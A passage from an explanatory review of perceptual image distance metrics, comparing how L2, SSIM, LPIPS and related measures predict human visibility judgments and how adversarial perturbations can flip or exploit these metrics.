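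A fair comparison with L2 therefore uses the square root of 1 − SSIM. Its ratios are about 167 for the panda, 239 for the macaw and 109 for the cat, compared with 143, 96 and 90 for L2, so SSIM still does worse on all three photographs. With first quartiles, SSIM does better than L2 on the panda (128 against 163) and much worse on the other two. The experiment gives no reason to prefer SSIM for setting a budget, but it doesn't show that SSIM is hundreds of times worse than pixel distance.

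Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of numbers into another. Sen and colleagues apply it to the pixel values of the two images, ignoring where the pixels are, so the distance between a photograph and a copy with all its pixels shuffled would be zero. Restoring each changed value to its original level is one way to do the conversion, and the movement this takes equals the L1 distance, so the earth mover's distance can never be larger. In this experiment the two distances were usually close, which explains why their ratios are so similar.

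The network measure is the distance between the two images' values in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, which has 2,048 numbers per image. On the macaw, the median distance at threshold was 1.8 for the 288 scattered red values and 13.6 for the PGD noise. This gap is hardly surprising, since the noise was computed to change the same network's output. A distance based on a different network might have matched people's judgments of the noise more closely. The result confirms that a classifier's features can be a poor guide to visibility when an attacker has targeted that classifier. It doesn't test LPIPS, which combines several layers.

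### How far the experiment generalises

The panda and the cat are clear counterexamples to the claim that some p works for every photograph. However, three photographs are too few to estimate a typical ratio for photographs.

Thresholds measured by the adjustment method depend on how cautious each person is, but the same 42 people judged every direction, so a consistently cautious person would raise all the thresholds together and leave their ratios about the same. Everyone also saw the trials in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected some directions more than others. That effect would have to be very strong to produce the gap between 62 and 37 steps.

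### Distortions chosen to be as unequal as possible

Sen and colleagues picked most of their directions by hand. Berardino and colleagues used the distortions that models of vision predicted to be most and least noticeable. They gave both distortions the same L2 length before scaling them, so the ratio of their detection thresholds would be 1 if L2 distance matched human vision.

Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models*, give exact figures for one observer and six photographs. The ratio of the two thresholds depended on which model had chosen the distortions:

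| Model that chose the distortions | Average ratio of thresholds |
|---|---|
| Model of the early visual pathway | about 380 |
| First neural network | about 13 |
| Second neural network | about 4.6 |

These are geometric averages, because the researchers averaged the logarithms. To detect a distortion from the early-vision model, the observer needed an L2 distance about 380 times as large in the least visible direction as in the most visible one. The neural networks' ratios were smaller because those networks were worse at finding the directions in which human sensitivity is extreme, so the smaller ratios aren't evidence for L2.

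One observer is weak evidence for the exact number, but the later experiment with 19 observers confirmed that thresholds differed much more between the early-vision model's directions than between the networks' directions. *Hierarchically Normalized Models of Visual Distortion Sensitivity* (Berardino, 2018) adds that the two models that found the most unequal thresholds predicted a smaller gap than people showed. The gap between the directions people are most and least sensitive to may be even larger, since no model is likely to have found those directions exactly.

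These experiments compared thresholds only by L2 length. Two distortions with the same L2 length can have different L3 or L-infinity lengths, so a ratio of 380 doesn't rule out the possibility that another p would work better. Sen and colleagues' pairs with equal numbers of changed values do rule out that possibility.

Berardino also tested changes that occur in ordinary scenes. He used computer graphics to rotate an object slightly, change how much light it reflected, move the camera sideways or zoom in. For each change, he took the difference between the two pictures and added it to the original in varying amounts. Ten people judged four sets of images. On average, all four kinds of change were harder to detect than random noise of the same L2 length. The distortion that the early-vision model predicted would be most noticeable was easier to detect than any of them, and the one it predicted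 would be least noticeable was harder. Berardino calls the results very preliminary, but they agree with the high thresholds for shifts and rotations in photographs.

Nobody can run such a test in every direction. According to *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, images have so many dimensions that measuring human sensitivity to even a moderately dense sample of distortions is essentially impossible. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, made the search more efficient by generating new images during the session. A neural network supplied 18 directions of change for each photograph, and the size of the next change in each direction depended on whether the person could tell the previous altered image from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its later ones. But Kamao and colleagues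 defined the size of a change by the network's features, so equal steps in their experiment need not be equal in any Lp distance.

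## Do structural similarity and learned metrics predict people better?

Every Lp distance fails to match people, but perceptual metrics don't always do better. SSIM did no better than L2 in the arrow-key experiment of Sen and colleagues, and Fezza and colleagues found that L2 ranked adversarial images slightly more like people did than SSIM did. The largest comparison of metrics with human judgments is BAPPS, a set of three-image forced choices from which LPIPS learned its weights. On BAPPS, LPIPS clearly beats L2, but SSIM does not.

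### How the metrics did on BAPPS

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 forced choices from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers judged each triplet in the training set and five judged each one in the test set. About 90 per cent of workers got at least 14 of 15 right on trials with an obvious answer, such as heavy noise against light noise.

The test set has six groups of distortions. The first consists of ordinary edits such as noise, blur, JPEG compression, colour changes, shifts and warps, applied alone or two in a row. The second consists of flawed outputs from 96 neural networks trained briefly to restore damaged pictures. The other four come from real programs that enlarge pictures, sharpen blurred video, colour black-and-white photographs or fill in missing video frames.

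A metric's score is the average share of people who chose the version the metric rated closer to the reference, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. The LPIPS column uses AlexNet with learned weights.

| Distortion | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS | People, as published | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 59.9 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Flawed network output | 77.8 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
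| Enlarged pictures | 64.7 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 66.8 |
| Sharpened video | 58.2 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 67.1 | 58.9 |
| Coloured photographs | 63.5 | 58.1 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Filled-in frames | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.2 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.1 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 67.3 |

The published figure for people is too high because its formula in effect counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the five workers who chose one version. If four of the five chose the same version, this gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but only six of the ten pairs of workers agree, which is 0.60. Even if all five workers guessed on every triplet, the formula would average 60 per cent. The last column counts only pairs of different people, which with five workers changes a published score of h to 1.25h − 0.25.

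By that standard, LPIPS predicts a person's choice on these patches slightly better than another person's choice does. This is possible because a metric can match the majority's choice every time, while individuals are sometimes in the minority. L2 scores about four points below the human average, but above it on coloured photographs.

Many triplets are close calls, which pull all the scores towards 50 per cent, so the differences are clearer where the answer is obvious. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) selected the 12,227 triplets, about a third of the test set, on which all five workers agreed. L2 was wrong on 20 per cent of these and SSIM on 19 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for LPIPS and 9 per cent for DISTS, which compares average activations over the whole image.

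Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to the same kinds of distortion that appear in the first two groups. The four groups from real programs are therefore a fairer test, and LPIPS averages 65.3 per cent on them against 60.3 for L2. AlexNet's features reach 65.0 without the LPIPS weights, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the classifier's features rather than from fitting to human choices.

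The BAPPS patches are only 64 pixels wide. In *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024), Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla also tested the metrics on CLIC, a set of 768-by-768-pixel compressed photographs. L2 agreed with 53.0 per cent of people's choices, SSIM with 56.2 per cent, DISTS with 72.0 per cent and LPIPS with 73.2 per cent. The gap between LPIPS and L2 is three times as wide as on BAPPS. Part of that difference may come from the method, because they first fitted a surface that converts each pair of distances into a probability, and the surfaces for L2 and SSIM fitted poorly.

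### Where SSIM fails

SSIM beat L2 in five of the six BAPPS groups, but only by 0.4 to 2.7 points. It lost by 5.4 points on the sixth, coloured photographs, perhaps because it ignores changes of hue. Zhang and colleagues add that SSIM was not designed for shifts and warps, which are common among the ordinary edits. On TID2013, an older collection of rated images, the best metric they tested was FSIMc, which compares hand-designed image features, and AlexNet was close behind. The advantage of learned metrics therefore depends partly on which distortions a collection contains.

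Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can be low for similar images and high for different ones. The SSIM between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy was only 0.36, while pairs that showed different animals or different faces scored 0.89 and 0.95. Any threshold low enough to accept the horse pair would also accept the others, so no single SSIM threshold can separate similar images from different ones. Sharif and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often SSIM fails.

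### Do the same metrics predict what people can see?

In Zhang and colleagues' separate visibility test, three people judged whether each of 9,600 distorted patches was the same as its original.

To score a metric, sort the pairs from the smallest distance to the largest. If the metric tracks visibility, the pairs that people called the same come first. Average precision is 100 per cent if all of them do, and roughly equals the share of "same" answers if the order is random. Over both groups of distortions, that share was 27.9 per cent. Severo and colleagues list these results:

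| Metric | Ordinary edits | Flawed network output |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 33.7 | 58.2 |
| MS-SSIM | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| LPIPS | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| PIM | 57.8 | 60.1 |
| LASI | 55.9 | 63.2 |

PIM is a neural-network metric trained on neighbouring video frames without human judgments, and LASI needs no training. On ordinary edits, L2 may do little better than a random order. Every other metric beats L2 in both columns, but none is best in both, and even the best is far from perfect.

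Among the metrics that Zhang and colleagues tested, those that scored well in the visibility test usually scored well in the forced-choice test too (the correlation was 0.93). This gives some support for using a metric trained on forced choices to judge whether changes are visible.

### More accurate classifiers can make worse metrics

Among networks built like AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between accuracy at classification and agreement with people's forced choices.

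LPIPS doesn't necessarily improve as classifiers do. Severo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that features from more accurate ImageNet classifiers could match human judgments less well. One plausible reason is that a classifier gains accuracy by ignoring whatever doesn't affect the label. Producing the same activations for sharp and slightly blurred photographs of a dog helps a network classify them but makes it worse at measuring blur.

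Training the whole network on human choices doesn't reliably improve its predictions. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted all of AlexNet's weights, not just the channel weights, its score on the two groups of distortions it had trained on rose from 78.7 to 80.6 per cent. On the four groups from real programs, its score fell from 65.3 to 64.3 per cent, below the 65.0 per cent it had scored before any training on human choices. The network had apparently learned how people judge the particular distortions it trained on.

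A metric doesn't need a neural network to predict people's judgements better than L2. LASI, which only measures how well pixels predict their neighbours, averages 68.4 per cent over the six BAPPS groups, compared with 69.8 for LPIPS and 63.2 for L2. Much of what L2 lacks seems to be information about how neighbouring pixels relate, which a metric can get from the image itself.

Tests from 2025 also don't show that one type of metric is best. SSIM did well when Mohammadi and colleagues tested compressed photographs, but no metric was reliable when Fazlija and colleagues tested unrestricted attacks.

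### LPIPS on adversarial images

BAPPS contains no adversarial examples, but Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on seven attacks, each at three strengths, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used the same visibility test as Zhang and colleagues, also on Mechanical Turk. Five attacks add noise, alter the data that JPEG compression stores, warp the picture or change its colours. The other two, PPGD and LPA, search for any change within a set LPIPS distance that misleads the classifier.

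The table gives the share of answers that were "different":

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

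People also called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different, so the smallest figures are only slightly above the false alarm rate. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

They found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, and how often people saw the change. Each point in that correlation is an average over all the images from one attack at one strength, so it rests on at most 21 points and not on 2,800 pairs. Averages can line up perfectly even when a metric is poor at judging individual images. In this invented example, each attack has two images:

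| Attack | LPIPS | People who see the change | Average LPIPS | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.3 | 20% and 0% | 0.2 | 10% |
| B | 0.3 and 0.5 | 40% and 20% | 0.4 | 30% |
| C | 0.5 and 0.7 | 60% and 40% | 0.6 | 50% |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Across the six individual images the correlation is only 0.45, and within each attack the metric puts the two images in the wrong order. The real data may be nothing like this, but a correlation of 0.94 between averages doesn't rule it out. The wide range of strengths also raises the correlation, as it did in the experiment by Fezza and colleagues.

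Laidlaw and colleagues show the correlations for L2 and SSIM only in a chart, but they say that LPIPS beat L2 even with an untrained network. In BAPPS, too, a network with random weights scored slightly higher than L2, at 64.3 per cent against 63.2. Comparing small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels therefore gives LPIPS some of its advantage, even without training.

The last two rows of the table are a more direct test of LPIPS as a budget. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people saw 9 per cent of PPGD's changes and 27 per cent of LPA's. LPA is better at misleading classifiers, but its changes were easier to see at every budget. Changes within the same LPIPS budget, like those within the same Lp budget, can therefore differ considerably in visibility depending on how the algorithm searches for them.

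Still, LPIPS put noise, warping and recolouring on roughly the same scale, which no Lp distance can do. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS gave similar distances to attacks that were about equally visible, while Lp distances varied greatly between these types of attack.

### Reversing a metric's verdict with faint noise

Nobody designed the distortions in BAPPS to exploit a metric, but an attacker who knows which metric limits the changes can search for that metric's mistakes. Ghildyal and Liu measured how easy this is on the 12,227 triplets for which people's judgments had been unanimous. In each triplet, they altered the version that the metric rated closer to the reference until the metric rated it farther away than the other version or the attack ran out of attempts.

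They adapted ordinary attacks on classifiers for this. If the closer version is at distance a from the reference and the other is at distance b, the attack tries to lower b / (a + b). With distances of 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio starts at 0.8, and the metric's ranking reverses when it falls below 0.5. The PGD attack had about 30 rounds and could change each value by at most 3.8 on a 255-step scale. A second attack could change only one pixel, but by any amount.

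The flip rates below cover the triplets that each metric judged correctly before the attack. The "right after PGD" column gives the share of all 12,227 triplets on which the metric still agreed with people.

| Metric | Right before attack | Flipped by PGD | Right after PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 61% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% | 82% |
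| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 11% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% | 67% |

LPIPS was the most accurate metric before the PGD attack and much less accurate than L2 after it. DISTS was the most robust to PGD, but one pixel was enough to reverse two thirds of its correct results.

Adding a perturbation δ to an image can change its L2 distance from the reference by at most the length of δ, for the same reason that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. Suppose two versions of an image differ from the reference by a root-mean-square of 20 and 25 steps. A perturbation of at most 3.8 steps per value can move the closer one to 23.8 at most, so it still ranks as closer. A perturbation of that size can reverse the ranking only if the two distances are within 3.8 steps of each other. In LPIPS, by contrast, a small change in the pixels can produce a much larger change in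 the activations.

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye, without a participant study, that the changes were imperceptible. They are probably right about most of the PGD changes. Those that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet had an average root-mean-square size of 1.3 steps, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study reported a difference for only 11 per cent of the noise with a budget of 4/255. The claim is more doubtful for the single-pixel change, because the pixel can change across its full range and might show up as a dot in a patch only 64 pixels wide.

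But the flips would be mistakes even if people could see some of the changes. All five workers had judged one version closer to the reference, often because the other was clearly blurred or distorted. Faint noise on the better version would rarely make them prefer the worse one.

The flip rate also depends on how closely matched the two versions are. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other collections, PieAPP and CLIC, at 256 by 256 pixels. From PieAPP, they kept only triplets on which more than 85 per cent of people preferred the same version. Even with such clear preferences, the attack flipped 73 per cent of the correct verdicts for LPIPS and 37 per cent for SSIM, compared with 6 per cent for L2 and 4 per cent for DISTS. On CLIC it flipped between 87 and 100 per cent for all four metrics, probably because many of the compressed versions were nearly tied.

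These attacks undermine necessity by showing that an image can look the same and still exceed an LPIPS budget. An attacker who works within an LPIPS budget instead wants a low distance for a change that people can see. Ghildyal and Liu also tried this. By slightly perturbing the version that people had found less similar, they brought its LPIPS distance below that of the better version in 60 per cent of the triplets where LPIPS had originally agreed with people. This undermines sufficiency, since a distortion that people noticed could get a lower distance than a milder one.

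A metric is harder to fool when the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. Ghildyal and Liu tested other metrics on 2,726 slightly warped patches that had reversed the rankings of LPIPS with AlexNet. The patches reversed 4 per cent of the correct rankings of L2 and SSIM, 6 per cent of those of DISTS and 31 per cent of those of PIM. After 20 rounds of added PGD noise, the rates rose to 12 per cent for L2, 26 per cent for SSIM and 33 per cent for DISTS. Checking images with a second metric would therefore catch many but not all of the changes that exploit the first.

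### Training a metric to resist attacks

Training a classifier on adversarial examples is a common way to make it harder to fool. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to LPIPS. At each training step, an attack perturbs one of the two versions in a BAPPS triplet to make the prediction of people's choice as wrong as possible. The training then adjusts the channel weights to improve the prediction despite the perturbation, leaving AlexNet unchanged.

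The researchers trained one version of R-LPIPS against L-infinity attacks and another against L2 attacks. These are the average scores over the six BAPPS groups, first without an attack and then with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 on both versions:

| Metric | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8 | 58.7 |
| R-LPIPS, trained against L-infinity | 69.2 | 62.5 |
| R-LPIPS, trained against L2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

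Training R-LPIPS against L-infinity attacks recovers about a third of the accuracy that LPIPS loses under attack. Without an attack, average accuracy falls only a little, but accuracy on ordinary edits drops from 74.6 to 70.9 per cent. The version trained against L2 attacks drops less on those edits, to 73.2 per cent, but is easier to attack. Under attack, the better version of R-LPIPS is still slightly less accurate than plain L2 distance is without an attack.

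The attacks in this test were probably weak. A strong attack should bring the score well below 50 per cent, because it makes the metric rank the version that most people rejected above the other. Neither LPIPS nor R-LPIPS fell below 50 per cent in any of the six groups. Ghildyal and Liu used a perturbation no larger than the one in this test, and under their attack LPIPS was right on only 20 per cent of the triplets on which people had agreed. R-LPIPS's performance against an attack of that strength is unknown.

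Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for small perturbations that produce a large LPIPS distance. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, they pushed nearly all of their ImageNet photographs above an LPIPS distance of 0.5, while R-LPIPS gave the same images much lower values. They cite Laidlaw and colleagues for treating 0.5 as the point above which people can see a difference, but that study doesn't establish such a threshold. People saw 9 to 27 per cent of the changes at an LPIPS budget of 0.5, and fewer than half at a budget of 1.

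The comparison has two other weaknesses. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each pixel value change by almost 13 of the 255 steps. People can often see changes that large, so a high LPIPS value may be partly correct. R-LPIPS also has different weights, and smaller weights produce smaller distances for every pair of images, similar or not, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for both metrics. Interpreting R-LPIPS values would require a study that measured where on its scale people begin to notice changes.

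Adversarial training gives no guarantee, as Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge, since a stronger attack may succeed where the training attack failed. A guarantee like L2's would require a network φ whose activations can't change much faster than the pixels:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of images x and y and some known constant K. A perturbation δ could then change the metric's distance by at most K times the length of δ, whatever the attack. If the metric rated one version closer by a margin m, no perturbation of that version shorter than m / K could reverse the verdict.

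This would solve only half of the problem. The condition limits how much a metric can exaggerate a small change, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding visible changes that the metric underrates. Even a metric that gave every pair of images a distance of 0 would satisfy it. Preventing these attacks would require a lower limit on the distance for every change people can see, and nobody has measured human sensitivity in every direction.

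### Recent benchmarks still use L-infinity budgets

Perceptual metrics have not replaced Lp budgets in research on adversarial images. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built *RAID*, a collection of 216,000 adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They perturbed 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 generated images with three attacks, each at L-infinity budgets of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255.

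Eddoubi and colleagues describe such modifications as often imperceptible. This is plausible for their smallest budget, since people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study reported a difference in 39 per cent of pairs at 8/255, but not for their largest, which Elsayed and colleagues chose because people would notice the changes on a screen.
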